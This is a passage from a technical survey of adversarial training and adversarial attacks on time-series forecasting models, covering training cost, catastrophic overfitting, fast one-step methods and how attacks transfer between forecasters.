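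Sampling from probabilistic forecasters such as DeepVAR makes the attacker's gradient noisy, and the noise can flip the signs that PGD follows. If a gradient entry's true value is half the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate, one sample gives the wrong sign 31% of the time. Averaging 16 samples cuts this to 2%, but each attack step takes 16 times the computation.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack on a year's 8,569 overlapping hourly windows takes over 94,000 passes per epoch. Most of these passes perturb the same readings again in slightly different windows. If the attacker must use the same false value for a reading in every window that contains it, as Su and colleagues required, the trainer can no longer find the worst case for each window separately.

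**Unbounded squared error.** The gradient of squared error with respect to the forecast is twice the error, so it has no limit, whereas the gradient of a classifier's cross-entropy loss with respect to each output score lies between $-1$ and 1. On Heinrich and colleagues' undefended German wind model, PGD made the squared error 78 times as large. If a developer starts adversarial training from such a model, a step size tuned on clean data will probably be much too large.

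A few windows can also dominate a batch. If 99 windows have an error of 1 and one has an error of 20, that one accounts for 80% of the squared loss. As the weights change, a different window may come to have the largest error and change the direction of the update. Large errors also raise $L_{\theta x}$, which allows larger jumps in the gradient. The absolute error has a bounded gradient with respect to the forecast, but that gradient jumps wherever the forecast is exactly right, even without an attack.

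### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is well known in image classifiers. Error under attack on test images is typically lowest partway through training, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then rises while the training error keeps falling. The best weights are therefore those from that low point. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues cite earlier findings that a large enough network can bring its adversarial training error almost to zero, and that more training data narrows the gap between training and test error.

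Forecasting models could be especially prone to overfitting because they have less independent data than the number of windows suggests. With a look-back and a horizon of 96 hours each, a year of hourly readings contains only 45 windows that share no readings. A large network could learn to resist perturbations of those weeks without becoming robust in others. Training on many series at once would reduce the risk, unless the series rise and fall together.

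A developer can detect robust overfitting by tracking the forecaster's error under attack on a later stretch of data held out of training. The attack has to target the current weights, because the error on stored perturbations from a fixed surrogate would fall steadily as the forecaster learned to cancel them, whether or not it was becoming more robust. The developer also needs the clean error on the same stretch, because an unusual season can raise both errors without any overfitting.

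## Ways of making the training faster or more stable

Developers can speed up adversarial training by taking fewer attack steps or by reusing perturbations. If training stalls, it can help to start with an easier version of the attack and work up to the full one. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the basic methods date from 2019 and 2020.

### What the perturbations cost

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 windows for 50 epochs. A pass is one run of a window forwards and backwards through a model. In each epoch, ten-step PGD takes ten passes per window for the attack and one for the weight update. A one-step attack takes one pass for each. Stored perturbations need no attack passes during training, but the developer has to compute them first, here with ten-step PGD on a surrogate the same size as the forecaster.

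| Source of perturbations | Passes before training | Passes per epoch | Total for 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Ten-step PGD on the forecaster | 0 | 110,000 | 5,500,000 |
| One-step attack on the forecaster | 0 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stored, from an existing surrogate | 100,000 | 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Stored, from a surrogate first trained for 50 epochs | 600,000 | 10,000 | 1,100,000 |

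Storing the surrogate's perturbations takes less total computation than one-step attacks after ten epochs if the surrogate already exists, or after 60 if the developer has to train it first. Four new surrogates, each attacking every window, would bring the total to 2.9 million passes, about half as many as with PGD. This saving is of little use if the forecaster learns to cancel the stored attacks.

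### Raising the budget gradually

A large budget slows the start of training, so Liu, Salzmann and colleagues begin with a small one. Their linear schedule sets the budget in epoch $d$ to

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_{\min} + (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min})\,\frac{d}{D},$$

and keeps the result between 0 and the target. With $\epsilon_{\min} = 0$, $\epsilon_{\max} = 0.6$, $D = 30$ and a target of 0.4, the budget grows by 0.02 per epoch and stays at 0.4 from epoch 20. A cosine version rises more slowly at first.

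Starting with a small attack budget $\epsilon$ and raising it to its target could help early in training, as the one-reading forecaster illustrates. The slope of its worst-case loss jumps by $4\epsilon|r|$ as the weight passes through zero. Early in training the error $|r|$ is large, but a small $\epsilon$ keeps the jump small. Once the budget reaches its target, the jumps are as large as with a constant budget, so the schedule does little for the end of training.

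On handwritten digits, the cosine schedule cut the error under PGD from 8.6% to 6.6%, and training worked over a wider range of learning rates. Warming up the learning rate instead did not bring similar benefits. On CIFAR-10, the linear schedule cut the error of a ResNet18 network under PGD from 55.0% to 53.5%. For a VGG network, it cut the clean error from 28.3% to 23.6% but left its error under PGD almost unchanged. The schedules don't save computation, because the number of attack steps stays the same.

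Liu, Salzmann and colleagues also cycled the budget, splitting 200 epochs into three periods and resetting the budget and the learning rate at the start of each. They saved a network at the end of each period and combined the predictions of all three. This lowered ResNet18's error under PGD to 48.6%. But a constant budget, with the same resets and with predictions combined in the same way, reached 49.0%, so nearly all the gain came from using three networks, which triples the computation for every prediction.

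Shaeiri and colleagues raise the budget in a single jump, by starting large-budget training from weights trained at a smaller budget. On CIFAR-10, they took a network trained at 8/255, where the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and trained it for five more epochs at 16/255. The resulting network had 32% accuracy at the larger budget and 75% on clean images, compared with 18% and 87% for a network trained only at 8/255. A jump to 32/255 gave 16% accuracy at that budget, not far above the 10% from guessing, and 33% on clean images.

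To find the reason, they measured the loss along a straight line from the initial to the final weights. At large budgets, the loss had a hump when training started from random weights, and gradient descent may fail to get over it. When training started from weights that were already robust, the loss curve was close to convex. Starting from weights produced by ordinary training did not help, so fine-tuning a clean forecaster directly at a large budget calls for care.

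### Making the attack more exact as training proceeds

Single-step attacks in the first 20 epochs made the final network of Wang and colleagues more robust, and they turned this finding into a method called *dynamic training*. It uses FOSC, their measure of how far an attack is from a stationary solution, as a stopping rule. PGD stops changing an image once its FOSC falls below

$$c_t = \max\big(c_{\max}(1 - t/T'),\; 0\big),$$

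where $t$ is the epoch. On CIFAR-10 they set $c_{\max} = 0.5$ and $T' = 100$ in a run of 120 epochs, so the attack becomes steadily more exact and runs at full strength for the last 20 epochs. Stopping early could save passes at the start, but a single slow image keeps the whole batch going, and Wang and colleagues give no timings.

On a small network, dynamic training raised clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4%. On a much larger network, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%, but accuracy under the strongest attack tested rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%. Clean accuracy on that network fell by about two points. A simpler method, which increases the number of PGD steps over time, gave the small network almost no extra robustness to PGD.

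For a forecaster, the stopping rule should divide FOSC by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FOSC can't exceed $2\epsilon\|g\|_1$, and with squared error $g$ is proportional to the forecast error. Without the division, FOSC would therefore start below the threshold on windows that the forecaster already predicts well, and the attack would stop immediately, leaving them almost unperturbed. The right threshold would also depend on the units of the data.

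### One backward pass for the attacker and the model

Backpropagation through a network can give the gradient for the input along with the gradient for the weights, at little extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both:

1. Run a batch with its current perturbation $\delta$ and compute both gradients in one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with one gradient. Add $\epsilon$ times the sign of the other to $\delta$, and cut $\delta$ back to the budget.
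3. Repeat this $m$ times on the same batch, then carry $\delta$ over to the next batch.

Free training divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of weight updates the same. In the example with 10,000 windows, it would take about 500,000 passes, the same as ordinary training.

Their CIFAR-10 results show what the replays do:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
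|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, 2 replays | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, 8 replays | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With eight replays, free training matched PGD training in about a seventh of the time. But each perturbation comes from the weights before the latest update, so it is always slightly out of date. Free training also goes through the whole training set fewer times, and with many replays this alone lowers clean accuracy.

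In forecasting, the perturbation carried over from the last batch could be useful for the next one, unlike with images, where it is unrelated to the new batch. If the next batch contains the same windows moved forward by one reading, the old perturbation shifted by one place already covers 95 of the 96 readings. Nobody appears to have tried this.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) keeps each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next, so that the attack builds up over time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a paper on language-model interpretability, keeps one set of adversarial variables for the whole of training and improves it with three steps per batch. It calls this efficient "but not principled", because training might leave the attack stuck at harmless values, and so its evaluations use a new set and more steps. Evaluating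 with a new, longer attack makes sense for any method that stores perturbations.

A developer could also refresh a stored set of adversarial examples at intervals. In the worked example, running ten-step PGD on the current forecaster every ten epochs, starting with the first, would take a million passes in total, the same number as running a one-step attack at every update.

### A single step from a random start

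Researchers had largely given up on training with one-step attacks because the resulting networks had no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that adding a random start to the attack was enough to make the networks resistant. They pick a random point within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, take one step of $1.25\,\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient, and clip the result to the budget.

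The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, with the same network throughout.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of $\epsilon$ from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of $\epsilon$, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of $1.25\,\epsilon$, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of $2\,\epsilon$, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
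| Free, 8 replays | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

A step of $2\,\epsilon$ ends at the edge of the budget wherever it starts, so every pixel changes by exactly $\epsilon$. A step of $1.25\,\epsilon$ leaves about three-eighths of the pixels short of the edge. This makes the attack 14% weaker on average if the loss is nearly linear, but the network trains on changes of many sizes, and that variety seems to matter more here than the attack's strength.

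PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than the one-step method in this comparison, although Wong and colleagues describe the one-step method as just as effective. Their one-step training reached 45% accuracy under PGD attack in 6 minutes, whereas the original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of that difference comes from a different network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training less than three times as fast. Free training also took about 17.5 minutes, because it needed 80 epochs while PGD training needed ten.

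With squared error, a random start can also lead the attack to the less harmful corner, as in the two-reading example. Trying several starts reduces this risk, and takes less computation with a one-step attack than with PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two 0% results in the table are cases of *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a model trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones. The model still resists the attack it trains on, so the failure doesn't show in the training loss. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this with robust overfitting, where robustness declines gradually.

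Catastrophic overfitting is caused by a form of gradient masking. The loss surface bends so that a full-sized attack step no longer fools the network, while smaller changes to the image do. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that a network with this problem resisted one-step attacks of size 6/255 but not of size 2/255, although smaller changes should be easier to resist. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the effect to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a particular trigger in its input.

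Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in robustness almost batch by batch on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, mostly within 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving the weights from their pre-collapse to their post-collapse values changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so the loss put almost no pressure on the weights to move back.

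#### Detecting it

The standard check for a collapse in robustness is to run PGD on a small sample during training. Wong and colleagues ran it on a batch of training images and stopped when accuracy fell. This gave them a network with 39% accuracy under PGD, where the full run would have ended at 0%. The attack must have enough steps to detect the collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse.

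A developer training a forecaster would compare its error under PGD with its error under the one-step attack and watch for a widening gap. Ten-step PGD on 200 windows takes about 2,000 passes, a tenth of what an epoch of one-step training takes in the worked example. The dataset in that example has only 79 batches of 128 per epoch, so if a forecaster collapsed as quickly as Pan's network did, one check per epoch could miss almost the whole collapse.

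Teymourian and colleagues propose *PertAlign*, a warning sign that takes almost no extra computation. It is the cosine between the input gradient that produced the attack and the input gradient at the perturbed image. Backpropagation can supply the second gradient during the weight update. When the loss surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped, the two gradients point the same way. In one run, PertAlign began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under the one-step attack.

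PertAlign needs a different baseline in forecasting. For a linear forecaster with matrix $J$, error vector $r$ and input perturbation $\delta$, the two gradients are proportional to $J^\top r$ and $J^\top(r + J\delta)$. With a horizon of several steps, these generally point in different directions even when training is working, so a value below 1 is normal. A developer should instead look for a sudden drop from the forecaster's usual value.

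Testing with PGD can also fail to reveal a collapse in robustness. Pan and Yao (2026) report in *FastAT Benchmark* that one fast method, ELLE, had an average accuracy of 32.5% over three CIFAR-10 runs under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes a query-based one. The standard deviation was 25.3 points, which fits two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. The same calculation for 50-step PGD puts the worst run at about 37%. If this was the same run, a network with almost no robustness looked fairly robust under PGD. Pan also describes a run that kept its accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images while its robustness on test images collapsed. An occasional query-based attack is therefore a useful second check.

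#### Preventing or reversing it

Pan's method recovers from a sudden collapse by replacing the current weights with an average of recent weights, which many training programs keep anyway. After each batch, the new average is 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current weights, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches and changes too slowly to follow the collapse. The method makes the replacement when accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value.

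Pan combined this reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset averaged 50.5%, which matched PGD training with averaged weights and took about half the time. Four runs are too few to rule out further collapses. The method is also sensitive to the reset threshold. In a run with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated, and accuracy ended at 8%. The reset doesn't stop plain one-step training from collapsing, because there the average eventually drifts as well.

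Teymourian and colleagues instead adjust the step size. Their method, SORA, shortens the step when the loss surface's curvature would make a full step overshoot, and varies its length at random from pixel to pixel. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier methods that work on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.9%. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the longest permitted step. A method that seems stable on one dataset may collapse on another. This is a particular concern for forecasting because nobody has established which forecasting datasets are difficult.

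### Fast methods since 2025

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods with the same networks and training settings. They kept the most robust version of the network from each run, so a collapse late in training lowers the score without bringing it to zero. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
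| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| One step from zero | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| One step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |

LIET, from 2025, is a one-step method that removes label information during training to prevent collapse. On CIFAR-10, it came within half a point of the best PGD result and took 37% as long to train. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it matched PGD (19.9% against 19.8%) and took 40% as long. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this holds only against PGD without averaged weights, which is a weak baseline because the faster methods use averaging.

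Averaging the weights raised the robustness of PGD training by six points and took 1% more time, the largest gain relative to added time of any remedy here. It also smooths out the oscillation in the one-reading example, where the average weight is within about 0.01 of the optimum. Averaging works for a neural network when the weights being averaged are close together, as they are over a short stretch of training.

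No published study seems to have trained a forecaster with free training, a perturbation budget schedule or any of the recent one-step methods. Adversarial training of forecasters still mostly uses multi-step attacks, as in Anand and Pappas (2026). One-step attacks could work better on forecasters than on image networks. For a linear forecaster that predicts a single value, one step from zero finds the worst perturbation exactly, so catastrophic overfitting can't occur. The risk grows with the forecaster's curvature within the perturbation budget, and forecasting papers often use large budgets.

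For a small dataset, the shortcuts may not be worth that risk. Wong and colleagues ran ten epochs of seven-step PGD on 50,000 images, a total of 4 million passes, in 17.5 minutes on one graphics card from 2018. At that speed, the 5.5 million passes of ten-step PGD in the worked example would take about 24 minutes. Saving computation matters much more when training large pretrained forecasters or training on thousands of series at once.

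## How well attacks transfer between forecasting models

A surrogate's perturbations are useful for training only if they also harm the forecaster. In Chen and colleagues' load-forecasting study, a transferred attack did 73% to 97% as much damage as one that queried the real model, but the surrogate and the real model had the same design and training data. Transfer is usually much weaker between forecasters of different designs. Su and colleagues measured transfer most systematically, and their results also help explain why only some perturbations transfer.

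### One false value per reading

Su and colleagues allow only one false value per reading, because an attacker would have to rewrite the meter's record every hour to use a different value in each window. But the best false value may differ among the 96 windows that contain the reading. For example, raising the 3 p.m. reading may increase the error of the 4 p.m. forecast but reduce that of the 5 p.m. forecast.

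Their method, MI-TGAM, settles these conflicts by adding up gradients. At each step it runs all the windows through the surrogate $g_\phi$ and computes, for each reading $v_t$,

$$u_t = \sum_{n \,:\, v_t \in x_n} \nabla_{v_t}\, \mathcal{L}\big(g_\phi(x_n + \delta_n),\, y_n\big),$$

the sum of the gradients from every window that contains the reading. It then uses $u_t$ in an ordinary momentum step, which moves the reading by 1% of its magnitude. After ten steps the change can reach the 10% budget. (The paper's formula multiplies the step by $v_t$ instead of $|v_t|$, which would move negative readings the wrong way. This is presumably a slip.) One pass through a window gives the gradients for all 96 of its readings, so a step takes about as much computation as a step of PGD.

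Adding up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading works much better than following the gradient from one of them picked at random, which is how Su and colleagues adapted the older attacks. Suppose raising the reading would worsen the forecasts for 60% of those windows and lowering it would worsen the other 40%, all by the same amount. An attacker who adds up the gradients raises the reading, which gives a net $60\% - 40\% = 20\%$ of the effect of worsening every forecast at once. A random pick raises the reading 60% of the time and lowers it 40% of the time, so on average it gets $0.6 \times 20\% - 0.4 \times 20\% = 4\%$.

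The forecaster TimesNet gave similar results on road traffic data. The one-step gradient sign attack raised its squared error by 85.9% with a separate perturbation for each window. With random picks, the attack raised the error by only 3.8%, which is 4% of that increase. MI-TGAM raised it by 15.5%, or 18% of the unrestricted increase.

### Damage to the surrogate and to other models

Su and colleagues tested four forecasters with different designs: FreTS (built from simple feed-forward layers), SegRNN (recurrent), TimesNet (convolutional) and iTransformer (a transformer). They used three standard datasets: ETT (electricity transformers), Electricity (customers' consumption) and Traffic (road occupancy). They used each forecaster in turn as the surrogate to attack the other three. The table gives the average rise in MSE.

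| Dataset | MI-TGAM, white-box | MI-TGAM, transferred | Best older attack, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 10.9% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity | 25.7% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Traffic | 9.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Transferred attacks did between a fifth and three-fifths as much damage as white-box attacks. An outside attacker would probably do less damage, because in these tests the surrogate and the target shared a training set and the attack used the true future values.

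The averages hide large differences between pairs of models. These are the rises in MSE on Electricity under MI-TGAM, with the white-box results on the diagonal:

| Perturbation computed on | FreTS | SegRNN | TimesNet | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 15.5% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 17.5% |
| SegRNN | 13.2% | 14.8% | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| TimesNet | 5.4% | 4.2% | 24.2% | 7.6% |
| iTransformer | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 55.6% |

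Perturbations computed on iTransformer raised its error by 55.6% but the average error of the other three models by only 4.1%. Those computed on SegRNN raised its error by 14.8% and the others' by 11.4%. Perturbations computed on FreTS and SegRNN are almost interchangeable. Those from either model do over 80% as much damage to the other as a white-box attack does, and both sets do similar damage to iTransformer.

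Damage to the surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of damage to other models. One possible reason is that iTransformer relates all the series in a dataset to one another, so small changes to hundreds of customers' readings can add up in a single forecast. SegRNN forecasts each series from its own history, so the changes can't add up this way. This explanation fits the results on ETT, which has only seven series and where iTransformer was the least vulnerable of the four models to white-box attack. It fits less well on Traffic, where iTransformer's own error rose by only 11.4% even though the dataset covers hundreds of road sensors.

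In the ETT results, some transferred attacks also did more damage than the direct attack, which Su and colleagues do not discuss. MI-TGAM raised iTransformer's error by 8.1% when computed on iTransformer itself, but by 9.9% when computed on FreTS and 10.6% when computed on SegRNN. Transferred attacks are normally weaker, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same reversal in an image classifier with masked gradients. iTransformer's gradients may be masked too, but the step size could also explain the result. With ten steps of 1%, a reading reaches the 10% budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction, so a surrogate whose gradient often changes sign produces smaller perturbations. Comparing the average size of the perturbations would show which explanation is right. In either case, testing iTransformer only with its own gradients would underestimate the risk.

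### Transferred attacks that lower the error

On the Traffic dataset, all eight older attacks lowered SegRNN's error by 1.7% to 3.8% when transferred. MI-TGAM also lowered it, by 0.1% to 2.7% depending on the surrogate. Even white-box PGD, adapted by random picks, lowered it by 0.8%.

On this dataset, almost any change to the input seems to reduce SegRNN's measured error, and Su and colleagues do not explain why. One of the older attacks, which searches for perturbations by Bayesian optimisation and uses no gradients, lowered SegRNN's error by 3.8% whichever model it attacked, including SegRNN. An attack can also reduce its target's error if the surrogate forecasts too high and the target too low, or the reverse, but this is unlikely to be the main cause here because the choice of attacked model hardly affected the result.

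An aimless perturbation is therefore a better baseline than the clean error. Relative to that baseline of −3.8%, white-box MI-TGAM added 7.8 percentage points to SegRNN's error. Attacks computed on surrogates also raised the error from this baseline, by 3.7 points for FreTS (almost half the white-box effect), 2.5 for iTransformer and 1.1 for TimesNet.

The Traffic results for the older attacks need some caution because the one-step attack and two of its ten-step versions have identical scores for every pair of models. The scores can match if no gradient changes sign during the ten steps, but that would be surprising in four neural networks. They would also match if a setting stopped the ten-step attacks after one step.

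### Why some perturbations transfer

Baronov and colleagues attribute transfer to how well the two models' loss surfaces align. For linear forecasters, $\rho$, the fraction of the attack that survives the transfer, measures this alignment. This explanation does not identify which parts of the loss surface two independently trained models are likely to share.

An attack can transfer better when the attacker sums gradients over windows. In the earlier example, the forecaster has weights 0.6 and 0.3 on the last two readings, and the surrogate has weights 1.1 and $-0.2$. A perturbation computed for one window raises the latest reading and lowers the one before it, which has only a third of the maximum possible effect on the forecaster. But each reading is the latest in one window and the second-latest in the next. If the surrogate's forecast is too high by $r$ in both windows, the two gradients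 for that reading are $2r \times 1.1$ and $2r \times (-0.2)$, which add up to $1.8\,r$. Because the sum is positive, the attacker raises the reading, and by the same reasoning raises its neighbours too. The perturbation becomes $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$, which shifts the real forecast by the maximum of $0.9\,\epsilon$.

Forecast errors tend to keep their sign from one window to the next, because with a 96-step horizon neighbouring windows share 95 of their 96 target values. Summing gradients then gives a slow shift in the level of the series. Its effect depends on the sum of each model's weights, which here is 0.9 for both models.

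Good models agree on this sum because the training data contain many cases of both readings rising together and few of one rising while the other falls. Suppose two neighbouring readings each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their common movement (the sum divided by $\sqrt 2$) has variance $1 + 0.95 = 1.95$, while their difference, scaled the same way, has variance $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$. In a linear regression, the variance of the estimated response to a movement is inversely proportional to the variance of that movement in the data. Two models fitted to different years will therefore disagree about six times as much ($\sqrt{1.95/0.05} \approx 6.2$) on the response to the difference as on the response to the common movement.

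Perturbations that resemble ordinary movements of the series should transfer well, while those that resemble nothing in the data should mostly exploit quirks of one model. Su and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In one sample from the Traffic dataset, MI-TGAM's perturbations followed similar paths on all four surrogates, while those of an older momentum attack were erratic and differed widely between surrogates. On the Electricity dataset, MI-TGAM's perturbations also looked smoother.

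Su and colleagues found stronger evidence when they let the older attacks use a separate perturbation for each window. For the one-step attack computed on TimesNet with Traffic data, the increase in error went from 3.8% to 85.9% on TimesNet, but only from 0.9% to 1.5% on FreTS and from 1.2% to 2.0% on iTransformer. Nearly all of the extra damage was therefore specific to TimesNet. MI-TGAM, still limited to one false value per reading, did more damage to both FreTS (2.2%) and iTransformer (3.1%). This comparison used only one surrogate and one dataset.

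Summing gradients over windows removes effects specific to one window but leaves some that are specific to the model. If TimesNet reacts to a pattern in the same unusual way in every window, the gradients for that reaction also add up. This may be why MI-TGAM's perturbations from TimesNet and iTransformer still transfer poorly.

### From a single-series model to a multivariate one

Liu and colleagues, who developed the mini-max defence, tested a harder kind of transfer. Their target was DeepVAR, which forecasts ten customers' electricity use together, and their surrogate was DeepAR, which forecasts one series from its own past. They used DeepAR to compute an attack on the forecast for customer 5, gave customer 5's altered history to DeepVAR, and measured the error in DeepVAR's forecast for customer 1.

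The transferred attack, which altered only customer 5, raised DeepVAR's quantile loss from 0.288 to 0.322. An attack computed on DeepVAR itself, with the same restriction, raised it to 0.390, so the transferred attack's increase was a third as large. Liu and colleagues present this as a failure to transfer, although the best surrogate achieved about the same share against iTransformer on Electricity.

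Attacks probably transfer weakly here because DeepAR's gradient shows which changes to customer 5's history affect the forecast for customer 5, while DeepVAR may use that history differently when it forecasts customer 1. The two models should respond similarly to a change only where the customers share a pattern, such as a cold evening that raises both loads.

The experiment is too small to estimate the share with any confidence. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues ran the DeepVAR attack on one other series, and the loss was 0.341 instead of 0.390. That difference of 0.049 is larger than the whole effect of the transferred attack, 0.034. They also didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size. The budget was half the largest reading in the window, so some of the rise in loss could have come from the size of the changes rather than their direction. The DeepAR attack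 also had an advantage, because the DeepVAR attack had picked customer 5 as the most damaging series to alter.

### Weather models

An outsider attacking a weather model particularly needs attacks that transfer from another model, because queries are slow. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an operational model with a 12-hour time step makes only two forecasts a day, so 1,000 queries, a low number for this kind of attack, would take 500 days. Training a copy on the model's published forecasts would also be slow, because the attacker cannot choose the inputs. If a weather service kept its model secret, the obvious surrogate would be one of the open models.

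Imgrund and colleagues attacked only GenCast. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, tested whether their attack carries over to GraphCast, another Google model, and found that it had a weaker effect there. This was a fairly favourable case for transfer, because both models were trained on the same kind of historical weather record.

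Ueyama and colleagues wanted to know which small changes to the atmosphere might reduce extreme rainfall, not how to mislead forecasters. They used transfer to a second model as one test of whether a change is physically plausible. They reasoned that a change that works through real weather processes should affect any good model, while one that exploits a quirk of GenCast should not transfer.

Using 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022, they compared the attack with their own method, which keeps GenCast's output closer to realistic weather. The attack reduced the forecast rain more, but in cases in India and Mozambique, the rain almost vanished from the target area without any increase nearby. With the more realistic method, the reduction was smaller and some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, as expected in a real atmosphere. The attack also distorted forecasts more in the rest of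 the world.

Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, computed perturbations directly on a version of GraphCast and could control the forecast tracks of tropical cyclones, although the resulting storms had unrealistic patterns of temperature and wind. The weak transfer from GenCast is therefore probably due to differences between the two models' vulnerabilities rather than general robustness in GraphCast.

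### An attack that needs no surrogate

If forecasters agree most about ordinary movements of the series, an attacker may not need a surrogate. Anand and Pappas showed this for Spacetime, a state-space forecaster that they also hardened by adversarial training. Most of Spacetime's operations are linear, so it behaves almost linearly around any given input. If a forecaster is linear, multiplying every reading in the window by 1.2 multiplies the forecast by 1.2, so the attacker only needs to know how much to scale the readings.

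The limit comes from an alarm, which sounds when the Euclidean length of the forecast error exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Let $\|y\|$ be the length of the vector of true future values and $\beta$ the cosine of the angle between the forecast and the truth, which is 1 if the forecast has exactly the right shape. The error reaches $\tau$ when the forecast has length

$$\|\hat y\| = \beta\|y\| \pm \sqrt{\tau^2 - (1-\beta^2)\|y\|^2}.$$

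Anand and Pappas choose a forecast length that differs from $\|y\|$ by slightly less than $\tau$, then scale the input window to produce it. For an accurate forecaster, they take the usual ratio of forecast length to input length from past data and set $\beta$ close to 1. With $\|y\| = 1{,}000$, $\tau = 400$ and $\beta = 1$, the forecast's length can range from 600 to 1,400, so the attacker multiplies the readings by 0.6 or 1.4.

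The calculation uses the true future, but only its overall magnitude. A live attacker would lose little by estimating this, because the total size of tomorrow's load is much easier to guess than its hourly pattern. It is less clear that a 40% change is small enough for a nonlinear network to behave linearly. This doesn't matter for many forecasters, because they divide each input window by its own scale and multiply the forecast by that scale afterwards. Scaling the input then scales the forecast by exactly the same factor, however nonlinear the network is. The attack may therefore work on many models besides Spacetime.

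On electricity data, the model-free attack caused errors within the range that PGD caused at two step sizes. The table gives the MAE on three other datasets from the Monash archive, a public collection of time series.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.2607 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

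The model-free attack multiplied the traffic error by about 22 and more than doubled the births error. Anand and Pappas emphasise that it did at least 33% more damage than PGD with a small step size. However, this version of PGD was a very weak attack that left the births error almost unchanged and the river error below its clean value. PGD with more and larger steps would be a fairer comparison, since it has full access to the model and could find the same scaling.

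The river result also suggests that the attacks may not have been stealthy. The alarm threshold there was 10, and the Euclidean length of a window's errors is never smaller than their mean absolute value. If the threshold and the errors are in the same units, some attacked windows must have set off the alarm, because their average error was 12.43. Some clean windows must have set it off too, because their average error was 10.62.

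Computing a new scaling factor for each window also breaks the rule that each reading has only one false value. An attacker could use a single constant factor instead, but the attack would then do less damage or be more likely to trigger an alarm. Such an attack could make a meter read 20% too high all week, as could an ordinary calibration fault.

### Choosing a surrogate to train against

The most direct lesson for developers is to choose a surrogate by how much its perturbations damage the forecaster in question. The surrogate's accuracy does not predict this damage. In the results of Su and colleagues, iTransformer had the lowest clean error on Electricity but was the weakest surrogate there, while SegRNN had the highest clean error on Traffic but its perturbations transferred as well as those of any other model. Damage to the surrogate itself is no better a guide, as the 55.6% for iTransformer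 shows.

A small test before training would settle the choice of surrogate. The developer computes perturbations on each candidate for a few hundred windows, feeds the perturbed windows to a normally trained copy of the forecaster, and compares the rise in error with that from random noise of the same size and from PGD on the forecaster itself. If a surrogate's perturbations raise the error little more than noise does, training on them adds little beyond ordinary data augmentation. The comparison with noise matters because noise alone can change the error, as it does for SegRNN on Traffic.

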